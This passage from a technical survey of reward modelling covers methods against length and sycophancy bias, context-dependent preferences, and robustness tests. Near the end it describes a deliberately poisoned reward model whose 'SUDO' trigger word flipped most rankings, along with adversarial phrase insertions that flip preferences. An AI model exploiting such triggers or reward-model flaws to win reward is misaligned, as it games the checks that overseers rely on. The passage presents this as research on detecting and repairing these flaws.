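But a reward model that can represent interactions could fit every added comparison without ignoring length. It could rank relevant responses above irrelevant ones, treat two irrelevant responses as equal, and still favour the longer of two relevant ones. Whether it learns this rule or the intended one depends on its inductive bias. The ties added little in practice. A chatbot trained with RRM's scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% with them and 51.7% without them.

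The ties can also remove preferences that people really have. They teach the model that a polite answer to the wrong question is no better than a rude one, although people may well prefer politeness whatever the prompt.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add rewritten responses to this approach. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, with as few other changes as possible, and the better version gets the winning label. Making an answer clearer may also change its length, so Crome presents the same pair again under an unrelated question and labels it a tie. The loss for a tie is

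−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. This is 0.69 when the gap is 0 and 0.81 when it is 1, so training pulls the scores together.

The researchers trained Crome on UltraFeedback and compared it with an ordinary reward model and with RRM. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
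|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome had the highest average in all six combinations of language model and reward-model design tested, mostly because of large gains on safety. RRM did better on Chat-Hard in three of the six. Another test, reWordBench, alters the wording or formatting of examples without changing their meaning. Crome did best on 21 of its 23 kinds of alteration when tested with Gemma-2-9B and a design that compares the two responses directly. Its accuracy on the altered examples was still about 20% lower than on the originals, compared with 22% lower for RRM.

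The theorem that supports Crome assumes that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature, which is not true when making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The ties are meant to compensate for this, but they leave the same loophole as in RRM.

Crome can in principle handle requests for detail, because the language model lists qualities separately for each question and can include thoroughness when the user wants it. But the training data then depends on which qualities the language model lists. If it lists courtesy when a user wrongly insists that a sum is mistaken, Crome may produce pairs in which the response with a needless apology is marked as better, which would train the reward model to reward such apologies when it should penalise them.

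### Relationships that hold across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019, needs no list of good or bad features. Instead, the developer sorts the data into labelled *environments*, such as different groups of judges or sources of prompts. As Fokoué sets it out, training solves the following problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w, such that w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ φ) in every environment e.

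Here φ turns the prompt and response into features, w turns them into a score, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition requires a single w to minimise the loss in each environment separately. In practice, developers replace this condition with a penalty that grows if a small change to w would lower the loss in any one environment.

Suppose one environment contains only real mistakes by the assistant and the other only imagined ones. The best weight for "apologises" is +1 in the first and −1 in the second, so this feature fails the condition. But a feature that equals 1 for an apology after a real mistake and −1 for an apology without one has a best weight of 1 in both. IRM can therefore keep a feature that is good in some contexts and bad in others, as long as the network can detect what the difference depends on.

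IRM may discard a real preference if the network can't tell from the prompt where that preference applies. With Reddit and HH-RLHF as environments, for example, it would then disregard flippant jokes, which Movva and colleagues found to have opposite effects in the two datasets. IRM also misses any bias that every environment shares, so it would still reward length if all groups of judges favoured longer answers to the same degree.

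How many environments IRM needs is largely an open question. Fokoué states that it recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough, but describes the known bounds on their number as loose. Two may be too few. Suppose that length and bullet points occur independently, and that their correlations with preference are 0.6 and 0.2 in one group of judges and 0.2 and 0.6 in another. Neither feature is stable, but their sum predicts preference equally well in both groups, so IRM would not exclude it. Adding a third group in which both correlations are 0.1 would show that the sum is unstable too. In this linear setting, each environment after the first rules out at most one independent combination of features, so excluding k spurious features generally takes at least k + 1 environments. A reward model that has picked up dozens of small stylistic cues could therefore need dozens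 of environments.

One of Fokoué's simulations shows how badly a model can fail without such protection. An object's shape predicted its label about 85% of the time, while its colour matched the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% in the test. An ordinary classifier got nearly 99% right in training but only 14% in the test. A classifier that used only shape scored about 85% on both, but Fokoué specified that feature in advance, so the simulation does not show that IRM would have found it.

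### When nobody can name the feature

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate the features that matter from those that do not, using ordinary comparisons alone. Their method, CausalRM, starts from an *embedding*, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and response. It maps the embedding to two shorter lists, a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. Training then combines several goals:

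- The reward depends only on the causal part and has to predict the labels.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original embedding from both parts, so that together they keep its information.
- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.
- A small extra network, the *adversary*, learns to predict the labels from the non-causal part. A step called *gradient reversal* flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the rest of the model, which therefore learns to make the non-causal part useless for that prediction.

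Yang and colleagues aim to make the reward statistically independent of the non-causal part, which they explain as meaning that a change in length alone, for example, should not change the score. Independence requires more than that. Suppose that the score depends only on whether an answer is complete, that half of all answers are complete, and that 80% of complete answers are long but only 20% of incomplete ones are. Padding an answer would not change its score, yet 80% of long answers would get the high score and only 20% of short ones would, so the score is not independent of length. A theorem in the paper uses a more suitable condition, that the reward be independent of the non-causal part among cases with the same causal part.

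The adversary may not keep spurious features out of the score. A spurious feature, by definition, helps to predict the labels in training, so the adversary removes it from the non-causal part. The decoder still needs the information, which is therefore likely to move to the causal part, where it can affect the reward. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming several environments across which the spurious features vary, but the training procedure uses no environment labels.

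CausalRM nevertheless does well in tests. Compared with a standard reward model, it raised average accuracy as follows:

| | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same source as training | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |

In mathematics, both models did better on the unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar ones, so the unfamiliar datasets were probably easier and are a weak test of transfer. The dialogue results are more informative. CausalRM's gain there was uneven, and it did slightly worse than the standard model on one of the four datasets.

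To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the method from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, and 0.12 for ODIN, even though the last two methods had been given length as the feature to remove. Similar averages are desirable here because all the solutions were correct. On other tasks they could be misleading, because averages can be similar across lengths even when length helps on some prompts and harms on others.

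CausalRM was also more sensitive to the correctness of the final answer, which should count. When the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model.

For the sycophancy test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 16 times out of 17, so a model that scored only the phrase would give it about 2.8 points. In the test data, 30% of both kinds of response had the phrase. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on other datasets, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 and 1.1. This is impressive because relying on the phrase would have helped to predict the training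 labels. Without the adversary, accuracy on this test was 3 to 4 points lower, so the adversary seems to help, even if the theory does not explain why.

But a reward model can learn to ignore a stock phrase and still reward sycophancy. If it ignored agreement altogether, it would also stop rewarding agreement when the user is right. In the apology example, if real and imagined mistakes are equally common, a model that ignores apologies has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for one that always rewards them and 0.58 for one that lets their effect depend on who was right.

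Yang and colleagues could reply that CausalRM need not treat length or agreement as a single feature. It splits a joint embedding of the prompt and response, so the causal part could record whether an answer is as long as the user wanted, and the non-causal part could record padding. The design allows this, but a length test on mathematical solutions cannot show whether it happens.

### Measuring how well a response fits its prompt

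Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, bring in information that the comparisons lack. Their method, CARP, first trains a decoder to recover the embedding of a prompt from a response to it. The training data contain four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. What the four have in common should reflect what the prompt asked for, while quirks of style should average out. The decoder's squared error, s, then measures how far a response strays from its prompt, and it enters the loss of the reward model:

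loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · (s(chosen) − s(rejected))).

The constant k sets the strength of the correction. With enough data and a flexible model, the result is the ordinary score minus k · s, so a response loses points for straying from the prompt.

The decoder's error was lower for an original response than for a longer or more sycophantic rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was lower for a preferred response than for a rejected one 48.7% of the time, no better than chance, so s carries information about relevance but almost none about which relevant answer is better. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, CARP raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above RRM's 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher, at 75.5% compared with 74.5% for CARP.

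Lu and colleagues' theory for CARP assumes that a response's embedding is the sum of a part that reflects the prompt's intent and an artifact that is independent of the prompt. This makes the treatment of length clearer than in CausalRM, because a request for detail is part of the intent, so the length it calls for is not an artifact. The assumption fails if an artifact depends on the prompt, for example if chatbots pad their answers mostly on difficult questions.

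CARP has a problem similar to length bias, because it counts closeness to the prompt as a merit. When a user asks for something harmful, a good response refuses or changes the subject, which the decoder may register as straying from the prompt. Lu and colleagues switch off the correction in extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs for the larger model. Accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% with the smaller one.

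## Letting a feature count differently in different contexts

If people like apologies after a real mistake but dislike them after an imagined one, a reward model has to raise the reward for an apology in the first case and lower it in the second. Developers can train a separate reward for each context, supply the context as an input, or write criteria specific to each case. They can also keep one stable set of preferences and let context change how much each feature matters.

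### What pooling contexts can hide

Pooling equal numbers of real and imagined mistakes makes apologies seem to make no difference, although they matter in both contexts. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar case. Training a language model to be less biased about one attribute did not seem to make it more biased about others in the pooled results, but separating the results by context revealed significant harm on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

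Pooling can also reverse an effect, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In the six departments that *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) analyses, 44.52% of male applicants got in but only 30.35% of female applicants, even though women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments. A larger share of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) expresses the pooled correlation as the sum of a part from differences between groups and a part from differences within them. The pooled correlation reverses the within-group pattern exactly when the two parts have opposite signs and the between-group part is larger in magnitude.

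Preference data avoid the simplest form of this problem, because judges compare responses to the same prompt. If an apology wins more than half the votes in every context, it also wins more than half overall. But the preference can still reverse when features vary together. *More Data, Worse Decisions* (2026) proves that a linear model fitted to two sources of data together can reverse a preference that each source supports on its own.

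For example, suppose an apology is worth 1 point everywhere, while a worked explanation is worth 5 points in tutoring and nothing in customer service. The two features have a correlation of −0.5 in tutoring responses and +0.5 in customer service responses, and the contexts are otherwise alike and equally common. A least-squares fit with one weight per feature then gives the explanation a weight of 2.5 and the apology a weight of −0.25. The apology's weight has the wrong sign, even though its true value is the same in both contexts, because the model cannot weight the explanation differently in each.

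Sometimes the context is missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context* and give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 0.1 points of value from the information and 20% gain 5, including it adds 0.92 points on average. But if each user votes for the version they prefer, the version with the information gets 20% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores it −1.39 relative to the version without.

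Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on all pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking depends mostly on how many people prefer a response rather than how much it matters to them. To address this, they predict a range of scores for each response, where a wide range is a sign of possible hidden context. The range does not show which students need the grant, so the chatbot would still have to ask.

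### Supplying the context

With a separate reward model for each context, a feature can raise the score in one context and lower it in another, because nothing ties the models' scores together. But data from one context then does not improve the model for another. If the votes are close to even, 1,000 comparisons estimate a single gap between two scores with a standard error of about 0.06. Dividing them equally among ten contexts raises the standard error to about 0.2 in each, and any context outside those ten has no model.

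A single model that takes the context as an input can share what it learns. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide its error into two parts. Let p(z) be the probability of context z given the prompt, and Δ(z) the true gap between two responses' scores in that context. With hats marking the model's estimates,

error in the overall gap ≤ Σ p(z) · |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

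The first sum is the error the model would make even if it were given the correct context, and the second is the error from misjudging the context. For example, a model might correctly value an apology at +1 after a real mistake and −1 after an imagined one. If the two are equally likely but the model assigns a 90% probability to the mistake being real, it predicts an overall gap of 0.8 when the true gap is 0, and all of this error is in the second sum.

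Misjudging the context can be worse than ignoring it. In the apology example, the average loss is 0.58 after a correct guess about who was right, 1.04 after a wrong one, and 0.69 for a model that ignores apologies. Guessing therefore gives a lower average loss than ignoring apologies only if more than about 76% of the guesses are correct. A model that assigns smaller gaps when it is unsure can do better.

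To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples, paired so that changing the context reverses the preference. In one pair, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the draft about vitamins and history, and one entering a business competition should get the draft about sales. The context is either a one-sentence criterion or a description of the user's situation. The table shows how often each judge picked the right response.

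| | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The gain from training was partly specific to this kind of example. Even after thousands of examples of reversal, the model did not reverse its preferences whenever the context called for it. In another test, the researchers used real votes from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to prefer bad responses. The trained model agreed with 77.2% of the votes without the instruction and 51.8% with it. If it had reversed all its preferences, agreement would have fallen to about 23%.

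The criteria in this experiment are a simple form of *rubric*, a written statement of what a good response must do. A rubric can include the conditions that philosophers call enablers and disablers. For example, an apology might count in favour of a response only if the assistant made a mistake. This makes scoring easier, but someone still has to write the right rubric. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the context is "The preferred response is" followed by the response itself. Scoring is then trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the response.

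Accuracy fell as the context became less specific. When the trained model used one profile of a user for every prompt, it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's simulation of that user 80.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% without a profile. With a profile inferred from 32 of the simulated user's choices, it agreed 76.2% of the time, so unwritten context can sometimes be inferred from behaviour.

Preferences may be uncertain even when the context is known. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) trains a model to predict a distribution of preferences for each context. The paper tests the model on simulated drivers who choose their own routes, using only data on how often they took each road. When a planner used the predictions to assign drivers to riders, the squared gap between expected and actual cost was 1.6 to 25 times smaller on average than with leading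 alternatives.

### Stable preferences and calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose a method that shares more between contexts. Their example is a kitchen robot arm that can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. They argue that the owner's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, and that the heat only changes how much the robot's distance from the stove matters. They call how much a feature matters its *saliency*.

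The robot starts with base features, each a number φᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 that describes one aspect of the state s, such as distance from the stove. For each base feature, a small neural network takes its value and the whole state and outputs a *calibrated feature*, φ′ᵢ, also between 0 and 1. In the main experiments the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + θ₃φ′₃(s).

The weights θ express the owner's trade-offs, such as how much avoiding heat matters compared with protecting a laptop, and do not depend on context. The networks account for all the effects of context. Each network learns which parts of the state make up the context for its own feature, so nobody has to specify them.

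One of the functions that the researchers used to simulate people's answers shows what a network should learn. For a distance d and a stove heat h, both between 0 and 1, the calibrated feature is

(d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3,

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If the stove is off, the feature is 1 at every distance. Moving from d = 0.8 to d = 1 therefore adds 0.76 at full heat, 0.26 at half heat and nothing when the stove is off.

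The robot trains a network by asking a person *contextual feature queries*. It shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also call the two states equal, as they would for any two positions near a cold stove. In an ordinary preference query, the person says which state is better overall, so the answer depends on all the features.

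The chance that the person picks state 1 follows the Bradley-Terry formula, P = σ(φ′(s₁) − φ′(s₂)). The label y is 1 if the person picks state 1, 0 if they pick state 2, and 0.5 if they call the states equal. The loss for each answer is

ℓ = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P),

and training minimises the average over all answers, with ties counting ten times as much as the rest. Ties are important because they teach the network where a feature makes no difference. Once the networks are ready, the robot learns θ from ordinary preference queries.

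Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated three tasks in which a robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil past other objects. Each task has three features, which can depend on the stove's heat and on the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. For example, a heavy block should stay close to the table, and a sharp utensil should point away from the person. The researchers compared calibrated features with a multi-task method, which learns one shared representation from preference queries about up to 50 different rewards. Both methods received 100 initial queries when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did, and then had to learn ten new rewards.

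Calibrated features needed about a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy, and their accuracy was up to 15% better with only 5 to 10 queries. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. The reduction in queries comes only after the initial queries, so the method is useful mainly when the robot will learn several rewards from the same features. The comparison also favours calibrated features because the simulated people's preferences had exactly the structure that the method assumes, and because the researchers specified the context-dependent feature for the method when there was only one.

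They also had 12 people teach a robot how far a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. The participants answered 100 contextual queries per feature, then rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers. Every trained version was rated significantly higher than the original, and ratings improved between 25 and 50 queries and then levelled off. Only six participants shared a general preference about distance from the person, and seven about distance from the stove, so a single calibration would not have suited everyone. Participants judged displays of what the model had learned rather than a robot at work.

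### Can a change of importance reverse a preference?

Distance from a stove is desirable when the stove is hot and makes no difference when it is cold, a clear example of a feature losing its importance. Changes in weight, such as the growing need for care as a cup fills, also fit the premise. All the functions in the simulations change weights in this way, making a feature's effect steeper or flatter without reversing it.

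If context could only multiply a feature by a non-negative importance m, it could not reverse the feature's effect. The feature would contribute θ · m · φ, which is either zero or has the same sign as θ. For example, context could make an apology with a positive θ worthless, but could not make it count against a response.

The networks in *Context Matters* output a reshaped feature instead of a multiplier, so a calibrated feature can rise with the base feature in one context and fall as the base feature rises in another. In the apology example, let φ′ be 1 for an apology after a real mistake and for no apology after an imagined one, and 0 otherwise. With θ = 1, apologising then adds 1 point after a real mistake and subtracts 1 after an imagined one. The method can therefore represent the reversal, although *Context Matters* does not test one.

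However, the network now measures whether the response apologises when it should, which is a different feature from whether it apologises. The preference stays the same only because the feature's new definition contains the reversal. Crisp does something similar in moral philosophy when he replaces lying with dishonesty. The redefinition may be useful, but it greatly weakens the claim that preferences never change, because almost any change of preference could be redescribed this way.

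It also makes the queries ambiguous. If the assistant made no mistake, a person asked which reply better respects "apology" might take the question literally and choose the reply that apologises, which would teach the network the wrong sign. They might also take it to mean a fitting apology and choose the other reply. The developer has to settle which meaning is intended before collecting answers, which requires already suspecting that the feature might reverse. Asking directly which reply is better avoids this ambiguity.

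When the stove's heat could take any value, the networks sometimes failed to learn even that their output should stay constant at zero heat, because randomly chosen queries rarely covered that case. This did not happen in the study with people, where the contexts took only a few fixed values.

### Do models use the context they are given?

A personalised reward model treats the user as the context. The usual method puts a few of the user's past comparisons in the model's input and marks which response the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested such models by swapping the marks, so that the same history described a user with opposite tastes. They kept only cases where every simulated user who fitted the new history would prefer the other response. When a model's prediction had been correct before the swap, the model changed it only 14.05%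 of the time.

The models did use the history in training. On one dataset, including it raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new examples was only 53%, and the researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as recognising the past questions. With accuracy so close to chance, many of the correct predictions were probably lucky guesses that didn't depend on the marks, so swapping the marks would not be expected to change them. Instructing the models to pay attention to the marks did not reliably help.

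Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, uses each past comparison to adjust a small part of the model:

W_new = W + η · v · (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ.

Here W is a table of the model's weights, η is the step size, k₊ and k₋ are vectors for the preferred and rejected responses, and v is a learned direction connected with higher reward. Swapping the preferred and rejected marks reverses the sign of every adjustment. In the researchers' simplified model, the adjustments then shift the gap between any two new responses by the same amount in the opposite direction. The prediction can still stay the same. If the gap is 0.5 before any adjustment and the user's history adds 0.3, swapping the marks changes the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, so the same response still scores higher.

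In the experiments, P-TTT changed its prediction 77.81% of the time. It raised accuracy from 53% to 75% on a dataset with two kinds of user, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty. On a dataset with more varied users, its accuracy reached only 61%. The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and all the users were simulated.

Much larger models have trouble with the simpler task of recognising that a preference does not apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations for AI assistants that remember their users' preferences. In each pair, the preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, the assistant remembers that a user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market. In one situation the user has enough credit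 for that coffee, and in the other only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

Eight current models first chose among the same four replies in both situations, and chose suitably in both for 23.6% to 66.4% of the pairs. When they wrote their own replies, both replies were suitable for only 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs, and the models relied on the preference in both situations for 71.0% to 92.0%. Claude Opus 5 chose the right coffee both times, but when it wrote its own reply to the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later.

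The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because another language model judged the written replies and the researchers excluded replies that hedged between two options. But misunderstanding the situations doesn't fully explain the difference, since even for pairs in which a model had chosen correctly both times, it relied on the preference in both written replies 71.8% to 92.2% of the time. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still relied on the preference in both situations for 54.0% of the pairs.

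PairPref tests whether a preference stops applying, as with the cold stove, but not whether it reverses. It also tests assistants rather than reward models. A reward model's task is closer to choosing between finished replies than to writing them, so the results don't rule out that a reward model could recognise a suitable reply that an assistant would fail to write.

### The cost of flexibility

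A reward model that can respond to context needs more data. When votes are close to even, estimating how much a feature's effect differs between two equally common contexts takes about four times as many comparisons as estimating its average effect with the same precision. The number of possible interactions also multiplies with the number of features and facts about the context, so twenty features and ten yes-or-no facts give 200. If none of these interactions were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about ten false positives.

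Flexibility also lets a developer excuse any error. When a reward model gets a case wrong, the developer can say that something about the context changed the feature's value. If every case can be its own context, the model can fit all past cases without predicting anything about new ones.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) shows how far such freedom can go. Its example is a robot that weighs moral theories, not one that learns from preference data. The robot is in a burning hospital in a blockaded country and can put out the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that could save many lives, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, the robot judges each action by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories favour the left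 room, and their starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of any judgement that depends on calculating consequences by 0.1. For the left room, this reduction applies to both theories, so their relative weights stay the same. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule, to save lives wherever possible, so it keeps its full weight. They then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1.

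| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Value under act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value under two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Total with the original weights | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Total with the adjusted weights | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot now goes to the right room, although both theories favour the left. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox. In the Berkeley admissions data, the overall rates for men and women weighted the departments differently, and here the totals for the two rooms weight the theories differently. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the reversal is not a fault. But the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since the separate departments at Berkeley were a better guide than the overall rates, and here the separate theories agree on the left room.

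Szabo and Modgil also prove that, under either of their two rules for adjusting weights, for any two sets of weights, some context turns the first into the second. Suitable adjustments can therefore overturn a unanimous ranking whenever one theory values the losing action more than another theory values the winner. A reward model with the same freedom to adjust its weights could be used to justify almost any ranking after the fact.

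One safeguard is to state in advance which contexts should change a feature's value, and why. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of whether language models apply professional norms, varies the stakes of a scenario to see whether the model's answer changes when it should not. The scenarios had to be chosen carefully, because higher stakes sometimes justify a different answer. For example, a professional may have to break confidentiality if the potential harm is serious enough. Only the professional rule determines whether a change in the answer is correct or an error.

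Under this rule, an apology would count in a response's favour if the assistant had made a mistake and against it if not. The apology's effect can therefore reverse between contexts, but the rule still makes a prediction for every new prompt in which a user complains, so judges' votes on those prompts could show that the rule is wrong.

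## Testing which features a reward model relies on and whether it transfers

A reward model that can represent the right rule about apologies may still have learned a different rule that fits its training data equally well. Developers can check for this in four ways. The weakest is to measure accuracy on new comparisons from the same source as the training data. The stronger ones are to reword the responses, change one attribute at a time, or use comparisons that other people collected. The last covers the most kinds of change, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

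### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually set aside some comparisons before training and later check how often the reward model ranks them as the judges did. Low accuracy means the model has not learned even the familiar cases, unless the judges disagree so much that no model could do better. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

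High accuracy does not show which features produced it. Oprea and Bâra gave the models four extra inputs: response length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score, and the similarity between prompt and response. The best result rose to 0.84. These inputs clearly help predict the labels, but length would help whether people wanted long answers or something that long answers tend to contain.

Held-out accuracy also gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose a user insists on something incorrect in 1% of the held-out comparisons. A reward model that ranks all of these incorrectly loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. With 2,000 comparisons and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is also about one point, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

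### Rewording a response without changing its meaning

A reward model should not change its ranking of two responses when someone rewords them in a way that people would ignore. In the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a widely used test set, the correct response happens to always put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, which shows that the models had been relying partly on the format to pick the correct answer.

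Wu and colleagues applied 28 such changes to RewardBench. Some imitate noise, such as typing errors or a translation into Spanish and back. Others are meant to mislead, such as a "# bad" comment after every line of a correct program. Large and small reward models all lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. Of the seven conventional reward models tested, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes, so the original ranking was a poor guide to which model was most reliable.

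To make a reward model more stable, they paraphrased each training response and penalised any difference between the two scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

Here s is the score that annotators gave, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α is usually 10. On RewardBench's harder conversations, the loss of accuracy after rewording shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Part of that reduction came from accuracy on the original wording falling from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the reworded examples rose by 3.6 points, to 57.7%. Training on paraphrases alone also made the model more stable under quite different changes, which suggests that the training did more than make it robust to synonyms.

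*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let h be the score that would represent people's real preferences, w the response they prefer and l the other one. Rewording turns the prompt x and the two responses into x′, w′ and l′. The reward model r shows *preference instability* on this example if some rewording exists for which

h(x, w) > h(x, l) and h(x′, w′) > h(x′, l′), but r(x, w) > r(x, l) and r(x′, w′) < r(x′, l′).

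People's preference stays the same while the model's preference flips. The researchers searched for such flips in three ways:

- *Paraphrase*: they found the five positions in each response to which the score was most sensitive, had GPT-4o reword the text there, and repeated this up to 15 times.
- *Added phrases*: they appended a warning to the preferred response and an endorsement to the other, trying up to five pairs of phrases.
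- *A trigger word*: they inserted "SUDO" into the prompt given to a model that earlier researchers had deliberately poisoned to respond to it.

The table shows how many initially correct rankings the first two methods flipped. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF, paraphrase | HH-RLHF, added phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
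|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B, trained for safety | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned 7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The trigger word flipped 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct rankings on HH-RLHF and 96.9% on TruthfulQA.

These figures measure how often a determined search finds a flip, not how often ordinary rewording causes one. The added phrases may also break the definition's first condition, because a warning that an answer is misleading makes a claim about the answer, and a reader who cannot check the facts might reasonably prefer the answer without the warning.

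### Finding and editing the features responsible

The same study traces the flips to features inside the reward model. A language model represents text as lists of numbers in which many features overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each list using many more features, here 16,384, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers averaged each feature over the words of a response and took the absolute difference between the two responses in a pair. They call a feature *unstable* if rewording changes the average of this difference by more than a set threshold.

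A small classifier can use these differences to detect pairs whose ranking has flipped. With the Llama-based Skywork model on HH-RLHF, it separated paraphrased pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for a classifier that used the model's original numbers. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had probably learned some patterns specific to GPT-4o's paraphrases as well as signs of instability.

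The researchers then tried two repairs. *Feature steering* picks the 200 features whose activity rises most after rewording and, in the setting reported here, almost switches them off. *Residual correction* leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a weighted sum of the features to its score. The weights are trained to restore the right order in reworded pairs and keep the added sum near zero elsewhere. The table shows how many flipped rankings each repair restored for the poisoned model on HH-RLHF, along with a control that switched off 200 random features.

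| | Paraphrase | Added phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, selected features | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| Steering, random features | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Residual correction | 26.6% | 92.0% | 21.3% |

The most informative row is the control, in which random features are switched off. Switching off the selected features works far better than this against the trigger word and moderately better against added phrases, so those features help cause the flips. Against paraphrases there is almost no difference, so the method has not found the features responsible. The study's explanation is that the effects of paraphrasing are spread over many features that also carry legitimate meaning.

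Steering also has side effects. Steering the Qwen-based Skywork model to resist paraphrases reduced its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer test set, from 83.0% to 59.6%. Residual correction left that score unchanged.

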